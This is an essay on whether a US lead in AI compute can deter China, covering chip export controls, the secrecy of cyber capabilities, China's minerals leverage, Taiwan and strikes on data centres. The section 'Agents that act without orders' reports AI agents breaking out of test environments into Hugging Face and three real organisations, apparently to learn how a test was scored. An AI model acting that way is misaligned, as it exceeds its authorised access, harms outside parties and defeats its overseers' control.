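China is harder to observe than the United States, where companies file permits and publicize their construction projects. A note by the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as minimums. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, with a likely range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end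 of 2025. At the top of that range, most of China's compute would have been smuggled.

These gaps matter less for deterring China than they seem to, though. The Chinese government presumably knows more about its own chips than any foreign analyst does, and it can see the American ones at least as well as Epoch can. The American hardware lead is much more visible than the secret American nuclear stockpile was in 1949. China's opacity is more dangerous for Washington, which could overestimate its lead and make threats that Beijing knows are weaker than they sound.

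### What outsiders cannot see

Even when it can see a data centre, Epoch often cannot tell which AI company is renting the chips there, or what share of them, because the contracts are secret. A foreign government would find it even harder to tell whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to plan an attack on its navy.

A model's abilities are also difficult to infer from the chips behind it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on strategy under uncertainty, notes that new algorithms keep reducing the compute that AI needs, which makes predictions based on hardware less reliable. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note that with enough compute to reason at length, a model can do many tasks that it fails when it answers quickly. A rival could therefore test a released model thoroughly,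 on its own chips or through a paid account, and still not know what the owner could do with the same model and a hundred times the compute.

A company or an intelligence agency could also train a better model than any on the market and keep it secret. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to detect advances made inside even a small data centre.

Two proposed measures are meant to describe a country's AI power better than a count of chips does. One is how fast the country can produce model output of a given quality, and the other is how long it would take to switch its compute to national purposes in an emergency. The second would be especially useful for judging whether civilian chips could serve as a military reserve. But a government has little reason to publish either figure unless it is flattering, and a rival would then have little reason to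 trust it.

American companies reveal a good deal about their AI because they want customers. They publish test results, sell access to their models and compete to announce new abilities, so China knows more about American AI than it could learn about a classified weapon. But this evidence concerns commercial products. China can see that the United States has very good models, and has to guess whether those models have led to anything that would hurt it in a war.

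### Revealing a weapon can ruin it

Trying to solve this problem by showing China what the United States can do often backfires, as Green and Long explain. Unlike a new tank, a hacking tool may stop working once the enemy learns about it, because it relies on a flaw that the enemy can repair. They give the example of reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea learned which weaknesses the Americans were exploiting, it could fix them.

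Submarine tracking has the same problem. The United States hid its success in following Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s because it feared the Soviet Union would make them quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, and the Soviet Union did make its submarines quieter. The United States needed years to recover even part of its advantage. While the secret lasted, the tracking would have helped the United States in a war, but it could not deter the Soviet Union from starting one.

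This dilemma largely does not apply to nuclear weapons. After the hydrogen bomb test of 1954, everyone knew roughly what the weapon could do, but knowing this did not help them protect a city from it. Governments can also display nuclear forces in a crisis. The CNAS (2025) commentary on American nuclear signalling recommends that Washington get better at exercising and deploying them visibly, which makes sense only because a bomber remains almost as effective after a rival has seen it.

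If a government tells its rival that it has a secret weapon but refuses to explain how it works, Green and Long expect the rival not to believe it, since a bluffing government would say the same thing.

They suggest deciding what to reveal by asking whether the capability is unique and how easily the enemy could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s, called CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The programme was hard to replace and apparently easy to counter, so the Americans had good reason to hide it. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to collect such intelligence, and the Soviet air defence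 forces would have needed a lot of time and money to change their radio system. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, reaches a similar conclusion about long peacetime rivalries.

A compute lead could make some cyber capabilities safer to reveal. An agency that spent years finding one valuable software flaw will guard it closely. An agency with a model that finds a new flaw every week can reveal one as proof, because it could still find more after China repaired that one. This may be the best argument that compute helps with the secrecy problem. But a flaw in a power company's software is useful only if hackers can reach the software, and gaining access to thousands of networks could take months. A demonstration would prompt China to search all of them for intruders, quite possibly with its own AI.

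Submarine tracking is a worse candidate for disclosure. A method that combined faint signals from many sensors might be unique, and if the United States revealed it, China could respond as the Soviet Union did, by keeping its submarines close to home under the protection of its own aircraft and ships. An American president would have to choose between revealing the method to deter China and keeping it secret for use in a war.

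Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a government can reveal part of a capability and keep the rest secret. For example, it can prove that it can hit a ship from a great distance while hiding how the missile finds its target. The United States seems to have done something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that they worked but allegedly fed it false details about how. By 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency had found no sign of a Soviet system to counter them. Green and Long say only that this may have helped deterrence, and anything stronger would be hard to establish.

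Holmes also warns that appearances can mislead. In the 1970s, Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck, where they looked formidable, while American ships kept their better weapons out of sight inside the hull. Observers could easily have thought the Soviet navy was stronger. A vast data centre might likewise make a country look militarily stronger than it is if its armed forces have little idea how to use it.

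Secrecy can hide a capability even from the officials who might threaten to use it. Green and Long report that the organisers of some classified war games ask players to assume that secret weapons will work without telling them what the weapons are. One participant called this "magic pixie dust". A president who knows so little about a weapon will find it hard to make a convincing threat with it.

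### Which threats a rival would believe

Even if China sees the lead and understands what it makes possible, it must also believe that an American president would act despite knowing that China could reply with nuclear weapons.

The threat of a disarming strike is the hardest to believe, because no president could be sure the strike would work. It would also be far out of proportion to a provocation such as the seizure of a small Taiwanese island.

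Shutting down electricity and payments across China is somewhat easier to imagine. It would still kill people, since hospitals and water supplies need power, and China could treat it as an act of war. China could also retaliate in kind, so any president who ordered a nationwide blackout there would have to expect one at home. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

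A limited response is the most believable. If Chinese ships were already crossing the Taiwan Strait, few people would doubt that the United States would use AI to disrupt the computers that manage their fuel and ammunition. Such an attack would target the invasion, cause few civilian deaths and leave both governments room to stop.

Threats below the nuclear level are therefore more credible, at least when they are narrow. But carrying them out would do less harm, and the inequality q × C > G depends on both credibility and harm. If China is 80% sure that it will suffer a harm of 20, the expected harm is 16. If it sees a 2% chance of a nuclear attack that would do a harm of 1,000, the expected harm is 20. Neither threat is enough if Beijing values Taiwan at 50. A modest cyberattack might still worry Beijing because the fighting could escalate to nuclear weapons. In that case, much of the deterrent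 effect would come from the American nuclear arsenal, and a nuclear-armed state with far less compute could achieve it too.

A president who holds back from attacking China usually does so because of the damage China could do in return, and rarely because of the price of the attack. A compute lead would therefore add most to the credibility of American threats if it protected American power companies, banks and military networks from retaliation. Using the lead to fix flaws in American systems may make a threat more credible than using it to find flaws in Chinese ones.

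The record in cyberspace offers modest support for specific threats. Lonergan observes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious hacking in general but have had more success deterring particular attacks in particular situations, and she suspects that AI will be similar. If she is right, Anthropic's broad claim that a large lead would deter "aggression" is harder to support, and a government would have a better chance of deterring a rival if it named the act it wants to prevent and the response it would make.

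A president would also need help from companies. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Lonergan notes that such companies may not share the government's interests. Some have large businesses abroad, and all have customers who would object if their service stopped because the Pentagon needed the chips. The government could probably force the companies to cooperate in a major war, but China might reasonably expect them to object first if the dispute were over a blockade or a small island.

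### Agents that act without orders

Credibility also depends on control. A government that threatens to attack one target has to be able to hit it, leave others alone and stop when the rival gives way. Several incidents in 2026 raised doubts about whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can do this reliably.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a supposedly isolated test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the break-in seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had approved these attacks.

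These were accidents at laboratories. A military operation would presumably have tighter controls and a clearer target, but its agents would also have more dangerous tools and face an enemy trying to confuse them.

Unreliable agents may frighten a rival without deterring it. Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance works because a crisis can escape its leaders' control, but it deters only if the danger rises when the rival misbehaves and falls when it complies. An agent that might break into Chinese networks even when there is no crisis raises the risk in both cases, so China gains little by complying. Unreliable agents may also make an American president less willing to act, for fear that an attack on a naval supply system would spread to a hospital or to an ally.

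Convincing a rival that an attack will stop if it backs down is just as important. Lonergan accepts that autonomous weapons might make a threat more credible, since nobody would have to order each step. But she warns that reassurance may become impossible if a government hands decisions to agents it cannot easily call back. The rival's uncertainty can be enough to make reassurance fail. If Chinese leaders doubt that an American attack would end when they withdrew their ships, they have less reason to withdraw them.

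Unauthorised attacks would also make it harder to send signals. Suppose an American company's agents entered a Chinese military network during a crisis, and Washington truthfully denied ordering it. A guilty government would issue the same denial, so Beijing might not believe it and might respond to a threat that nobody had intended.

### Whether restraint would be rewarded

It may be hardest to convince China that it will be safe if it holds back. Proponents of a compute lead want a lasting advantage, and Amodei hoped that democracies could make it permanent. A Chinese leader who takes this seriously has to ask what would protect China after America had won.

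An American promise to leave China alone would give China little protection. Even if the promise were sincere, a later president could break it, and by then China would be too weak to retaliate. During most of the Cold War, neither superpower had to trust the other this much, because each could destroy the other if it broke its word. A lead large enough to end China's ability to retaliate would remove that safeguard, so the same lead that strengthens the American threat would make the promise less reliable.

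Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because it can live with its position and has time to adapt. If a sudden advance would give the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker country has a much stronger incentive to strike first. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that a country that believes it is losing may respond in extreme ways, possibly with nuclear weapons, even if it has misjudged the race. Declaring that one side will win a permanent victory encourages this belief.

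Proponents answer with the share of AI's benefits that Aschenbrenner and Amodei would offer China if it stopped competing. If those benefits are as large as both men expect, a Chinese government might do better to accept second place and prosper than to compete recklessly. Proponents could also point out that the United States never used its nuclear monopoly to start a preventive war.

Offering benefits would make restraint more attractive than a threat alone would. But it would not protect China if the United States later withdrew the benefits or demanded more. The historical precedent is also less reassuring from the rival's side, because Stalin did not treat American restraint as a guarantee.

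A government could reassure its rival more convincingly by limiting what it does with its lead. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* proposes inspections that would confirm limits on weapons without exposing technical secrets, and a shift towards plainly defensive systems. Inspections would suit drones and interceptors, which inspectors can count, but would be much harder to apply to the uses of AI that China fears most. For example, the United States could promise not to use AI to hunt Chinese submarines, but much of that work would happen inside data centres, where China could not tell whether the promise was being kept.

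## Threatening to cut off a rival's chips

A government that supplies its rival with chips can threaten to stop. It could carry out the threat by refusing the next export licence, without attacking anybody or revealing a secret weapon, and the rival could count the chips it would lose. The threat is also easier to believe than the threat of a cyberattack, because refusing a licence is much less likely to start a war.

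Political scientists call this kind of pressure weaponized interdependence. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that states with power over a hub can use it against others. It describes two effects, which the Wilson Quarterly (2020) names. In the "panopticon" effect, a state watches what passes through the hub, and in the "chokepoint" effect, it shuts an adversary out. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international payments, disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

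According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions capable of using it. The United States has the authority, because Nvidia is an American company and American export rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It is less clear whether it has the institutions.

### What the threat needs

A threat to cut off chips can deter a rival only if four things are true:

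1. The rival still gets chips from the country making the threat.
2. It values them.
3. It cannot easily replace them.
4. It expects to keep them if it behaves and lose them if it does not.

In the inequality (q − r) × C > G, C is now the value of the future supply that the rival could not replace. Suppose the supply is worth 100 to the rival and its own factories could replace 60% of that value, so a cut-off would make it lose 40. If the rival is 90% sure it will lose the chips if it acts and certain it will keep them if it doesn't, the threat deters any action worth less than 36 to it. If it still sees a 90% chance of losing them if it acts, but also a 50% chance of losing them if it doesn't, the threat deters only actions worth less than 16.

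If a complete ban is already in force, C is zero because the rival has no more chips to lose, even though the ban may leave it much weaker. The more strictly the United States denies chips to a rival, the less it can deter that rival by threatening to cut them off. It could still offer to lift a ban in return for a concession, but that would be compellence.

Washington can compromise by selling China weaker chips and withholding the best ones, but the weaker chips are the easiest for China to replace. The threat of a cutoff would be strongest with chips far ahead of anything China can make, and those are the most dangerous to sell.

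Chips also keep working after the supplier stops selling them. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares them to generators, whose manufacturer has no control over the electricity once they are running. A government planning to blockade Taiwan could stockpile chips first, and a cut-off would then hurt it only slowly, as its chips aged and its rival bought better ones.

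Rented chips are easier to cut off than sold ones, because the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access the same day. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) recommends renting out chips in American data centres instead of selling them, partly because the operators could check who their customers were and watch for forbidden uses. This would let Washington both monitor how a rival used the chips and cut off its access. But a Chinese company that knew this would keep its most sensitive work on its own chips, and Beijing might not let it rent at all.

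### The case for denial

Supporters of strict controls want China to have less compute, whether or not it fears losing access to chips. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, objected to the plan to sell H200s there because, he argued, total computing power will keep driving progress in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. A group of Democratic senators warned that the chips would help the Chinese military build deadlier weapons and carry out more effective cyberattacks.

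Lokmat Times' *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025) reported that the senators also quoted DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, as calling its lack of advanced American chips its "single biggest impediment". A company may exaggerate an obstacle that excuses its shortcomings, but other evidence also suggests that Chinese developers rely on American hardware. AI Frontiers reports that developers trained 100 of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024 on it.

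Denying China chips could also help deterrence indirectly. If a lead in AI makes some other American threat more frightening, such as hacking an invasion fleet's supply system, then selling chips to China weakens that threat by narrowing the lead. By refusing to sell, Washington would give up the threat of a later cutoff to protect the other threat. But those other threats are so uncertain that a simpler argument for denial is better, which is that a hostile government with fewer chips can do less with AI, whatever it believes.

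### The case for keeping China dependent

Supporters of selling chips argue that a ban pushes China to build its own. President Donald Trump said that H200 sales would keep American companies ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials also thought allowing the H200 while withholding newer designs could slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

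Proponents have good reason to think customers will find it hard to leave Nvidia. Over nearly two decades, the company has built up CUDA, a software platform with large libraries of ready-made code for its chips. A developer who switches to another company's chips has to rewrite programs, retrain engineers and find new bugs. Some proponents hoped this would keep Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", a phrase Just Security quotes and disputes.

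If they are right, selling chips would help meet the third requirement, a lack of substitutes. But most of them want market share and say little about using the dependence as a threat. Making that threat would also weaken the dependence, because a customer who expects to be cut off has a strong reason to find another supplier.

Just Security argues that switching away from Nvidia's CUDA software is difficult but manageable. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia's chips and has since moved most of its computing to other hardware, including chips designed by Amazon and Google. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. If American companies can leave CUDA without political pressure, Chinese companies with strong government encouragement probably can too. DeepSeek is already adapting its models to run on Chinese chips, and Huawei is investing in ways to make CUDA work with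 other companies' hardware.

The American examples are strong evidence about software but weaker evidence about hardware. Anthropic and Google left Nvidia for other excellent chips that were in plentiful supply. A Chinese company that leaves Nvidia has to accept slower chips that are also scarce. China may therefore remain dependent for as long as it is short of good chips, even if CUDA stops mattering.

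AI Frontiers adds that American chips do not create a market for American models, because Nvidia's chips can run anyone's model, and many Western companies use them to run Chinese ones. Proponents often compare AI to 5G mobile networks, but a country that bought Huawei's 5G equipment also had to use Huawei's software.

The Chinese government has acted early to avoid depending on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. In 2025 it told companies to stop buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which left Nvidia with about 700,000 promised chips and nowhere to send them, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. That November it told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In December it required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.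 The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) lists both measures.

### American controls since 2022

The Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to weaker chips and more kinds of equipment, and required licences for many more countries to stop traders from rerouting chips to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes these changes as an effort to close loopholes. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that close allies could buy almost freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy nothing, and dozens of countries in between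 got a quota.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April, and it allowed them again in August in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department published its conditions for H200 sales to China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers or reduce the supply to those customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures. None of these conditions concerned Taiwan, the South China Sea or anything else the Chinese government might do,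 so the policy did not specify an action to deter.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, either Nvidia H200s or a comparable AMD chip. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Tencent got permission to buy all 150,000 chips it wanted, while Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of about 950,000. Tencent, Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD together accounted for nearly a third of the approved chips, and all four are now on a Pentagon list of companies linked to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on the list when officials approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

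Nobody outside the companies and the two governments knows how many of the chips arrived. Outlook India reports that none had arrived by May, although about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy them. It also reports that a Commerce official described the shipments in July as very few. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

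The estimate of 600,000 chips for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, for the three months to 25 October. If that paid for all 600,000, each chip would have cost $4,000. Yet a server containing eight of them was on sale in mainland China for about $900,000. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

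The price of those servers had tripled in a year, so Chinese companies want the chips, but their government wants them less. According to CNA, it planned to allow limited purchases for training models, where Nvidia's advantage is greatest, and to steer companies towards Chinese chips for running models. The government's demand matters more for deterrence because the government decides whether to blockade Taiwan. Washington cannot get much leverage by threatening to cut off chips that Beijing has already turned back at the border.

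On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but did not explain why. Chinese companies can still buy some weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had recently ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules, so a complete cut-off would still hurt them.

### The rule against renting

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of American cloud companies and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's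 *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.

The Commerce Department moved to stop this on 16 November 2026 with a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, a tiny fraction of the millions China uses. Exporters also need licences for most advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

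The rule makes sense as a way to deny China computing power. But it also removes the kind of access that would have been most useful for a threat, because the US government could have ordered the rented chips switched off at any time. In principle, the Commerce Department could still grant licences and warn that it would withdraw them if China attacked Taiwan, but it has announced no such plan.

The way Washington made the rule also weakened any promise to keep supplying chips in return for good conduct. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House. He attributes the rule to the scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing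 denies. Doshi's explanation is a critic's guess about motive. But officials had argued about Megaspeed for months before the rule appeared, and nothing suggests that Washington was punishing China for something it had just done.

Companies also learned that they could lose access to chips for doing something officials had once called legal, which gives them little reason to trust later assurances. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the department now claims its 2023 rules had already banned supplying chips to be rented to Chinese companies.

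The American government was also divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which the Commerce Department would normally do. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who concluded that Commerce had resisted to the end. On the day the rule came out, Trump told reporters that "you don't want to insult" China over chips. He later suggested that Nvidia might sell China the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were out of date. A week after the rule came out, he helped Huang, a leading opponent of the controls, get his job back.

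Farrell and Newman's second condition was that a state must have institutions able to use its hub. US institutions can block chip sales, but they have been much worse at doing so in response to particular Chinese actions and at restoring supply when those actions stop. To Beijing, the supply must seem to depend mostly on who is winning an argument in Washington. In the inequality, r is then close to q, so the threat of even a painful cut-off deters very little.

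### China's hold over minerals

China can threaten the United States in the same way. It dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for products including cars and missiles, and produces most of the world's supply of several other minerals that chipmakers and weapons companies need. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new American chip controls. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, during Trump's tariff war, and of more that October.

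American carmakers and their suppliers ran short within weeks. Analysts cited in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* say the shortages helped persuade Trump to negotiate. He and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and China suspended many of the restrictions.

China's threat to cut off minerals is one of the clearest recent cases of a supply threat succeeding. It was compellence rather than deterrence, because China wanted Washington to reverse tariffs it had already imposed. Minerals meet the four requirements better than chips do.

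| Requirement | American chips | Chinese minerals |
|---|---|---|
| The rival still has access | Only to weaker chips, since Nvidia stopped shipping H200s | Yes, for civilian buyers with licences |
| It values the supply | Companies do; Beijing limits purchases | Yes |
| It lacks substitutes | Mainly for training the best models | Yes, for now |
| Good conduct keeps the supply open | Doubtful | More or less, during the truce |

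Substitutes for Chinese minerals are very scarce. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China makes 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, though it mines only 36% of the antimony. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth refining at 91% and of magnet production at 94%. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up within ten months, but that seems very unlikely given those figures. Still, China's control of minerals weakens over time, because each restriction gives other countries a better reason to build their own mines and refineries.

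China faces the same choice between denial and leverage. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says China still forbids exports of these minerals to the American military or for military purposes. As long as China enforces that ban, it can't threaten to cut off sales to the Pentagon. Its leverage comes from the civilian companies it still allows to buy.

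For about a year after Busan, the two governments kept to what NDTV Profit calls a tacit understanding, in which Washington held back from new technology controls and Beijing allowed exports of the minerals. If so, China's threat may have deterred new chip controls for a while, but it did not deter the rule against renting. Beijing warned of countermeasures the next day, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months. A threat of economic punishment is hard to carry out when both sides would suffer and one of them also hopes for lower tariffs.

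### Whether the controls changed China's conduct

The extension is also the best evidence that American chip controls affect what China does outside AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing should hold off on new rare-earth controls partly to prevent "this spiral of additional export controls", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In her view, fear of losing more chips gives China a reason to keep selling minerals.

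But China had plenty of other reasons. The extension kept alive a truce that also covered tariffs, and the two presidents were due to meet again in December. Beijing decided on all of these at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of the chips. At most, the threat of further controls may have helped keep a trade dispute from getting worse.

China shows little sign of restraint in other matters. During the truce it restricted rare-earth exports to Japan, stopped selling goods with military uses to 20 Japanese companies and organisations, and gave its officials new powers to punish foreign companies that move their supply chains elsewhere. These measures make it hard to claim that American chip policy kept China from putting pressure on its neighbours, though China might have gone further without it.

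Xi did not soften his position on Taiwan either. On 19 November, three days after the rule against renting, he told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on the island to avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump had said beforehand that he would not raise Taiwan himself, and he could hardly have used chips to deter an attack on the island without mentioning it.

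### Taiwan's silicon shield

Taiwan may have a chip deterrent of its own. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's best chips, including Nvidia's. In a 2001 book the journalist Craig Addison called the island's electronics industry a "silicon shield", and Taiwan's then president, Tsai Ing-wen, used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The claim is that China will not invade because a war would stop the factories.

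The shield might deter China because China needs Taiwan's chips itself, or because it expects the United States to fight for the island to protect America's own supply. American chip controls could weaken the first reason. If China can no longer get advanced chips from Taiwan, it has less to lose from a war that stops their production. The controls don't weaken the second reason, because America needs the chips as much as before, at least until TSMC's new factories in Arizona can replace a large part of what it makes in Taiwan.

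Some critics of the controls, including the technology analyst Ben Thompson, therefore argue that cutting China off lowers its cost of war. They may also be right that it makes war more attractive in another way. If the United States depends on Taiwan's best chips and China has had to manage without them, a war that stopped production would hurt America's AI industry more than China's. A Chinese government that thought it was losing the AI race might count that as a gain. (Either side might also destroy the factories deliberately.)

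Cutting off China's chips in advance would weaken deterrence by leaving China with less to lose in a war over Taiwan, but it is unclear by how much. Suppose China's leaders expect a war to do them 100 units of harm through deaths, lost trade and danger to their own rule, plus another 20 through lost chips. Cutting off all the chips beforehand would reduce the expected harm of war from 120 to 100. That would matter if they valued the island at 110, but not if they valued it at 50 or 200. The controls also fall well short of a complete cut-off. They cover advanced AI chips and the work that Chinese designers do with TSMC on them, but Chinese factories still use large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips in phones, cars and machines.

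Chips may not have done much to deter China from invading Taiwan. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in the 1950s and threatened to take Taiwan itself long before TSMC opened in 1987, but it did not invade. The sea, the American navy and the risk of a humiliating defeat were enough to deter it. The Chinese Communist Party's claim to Taiwan is about territory and national unity, and a government willing to sacrifice thousands of soldiers for that claim might also sacrifice several years of progress in AI.

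## Data centres and chip factories as targets

A data centre cannot move, whereas a missile submarine can hide under the ocean for months and a missile truck can drive away before an enemy's satellite passes over again. Even an ordinary data centre can cover about 100,000 square feet, according to Mint's *Decoded*, and those built for advanced AI can be much larger. Data centres also need steady electricity and cooling, so an attacker can shut one down by wrecking its power equipment or cooling plant, without damaging the chips.

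Compute may give a rival a reason to attack first, whereas a second-strike capability removes that reason. If a government's threats depend on running millions of AI agents in a few dozen buildings, a rival that takes the threats seriously has a good reason to bomb those buildings first.

A threat's exposure to attack depends on when it needs compute. A strike on data centres does not affect drones that AI helped to design last year and that are already in warehouses. It does not erase a trained model either, because its owner can store copies in many places. But a stored model needs chips to run on, and an attack might leave enough for a thousand running copies instead of a million. Strikes most weaken threats that need a great deal of compute during the war, such as hacking thousands of networks at once. Civilian chips held in reserve are the most exposed, because they are meant to deter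 a long war, which would give the enemy months to destroy them.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have made data centres a new front in war, according to *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026). On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

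AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut off their power (Fortune, 2026). The water used to put out the fires did further damage. AWS divides its Emirati operation into three separate zones so that one can fail without taking down the others, but the drones knocked out two on the same day. Banking apps and corporate services across the region went down.

At the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). That month the company also lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took its whole Bahraini operation offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the site there and that Iranian state media claimed that it had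 been destroyed. On 15 September AWS admitted that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere by then, often using backups, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

Russia and Ukraine have been hitting each other's data centres. On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, and Russians had trouble with email, payments and navigation.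 The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the strikes as retaliation. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment in a data centre owned by the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup, which said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

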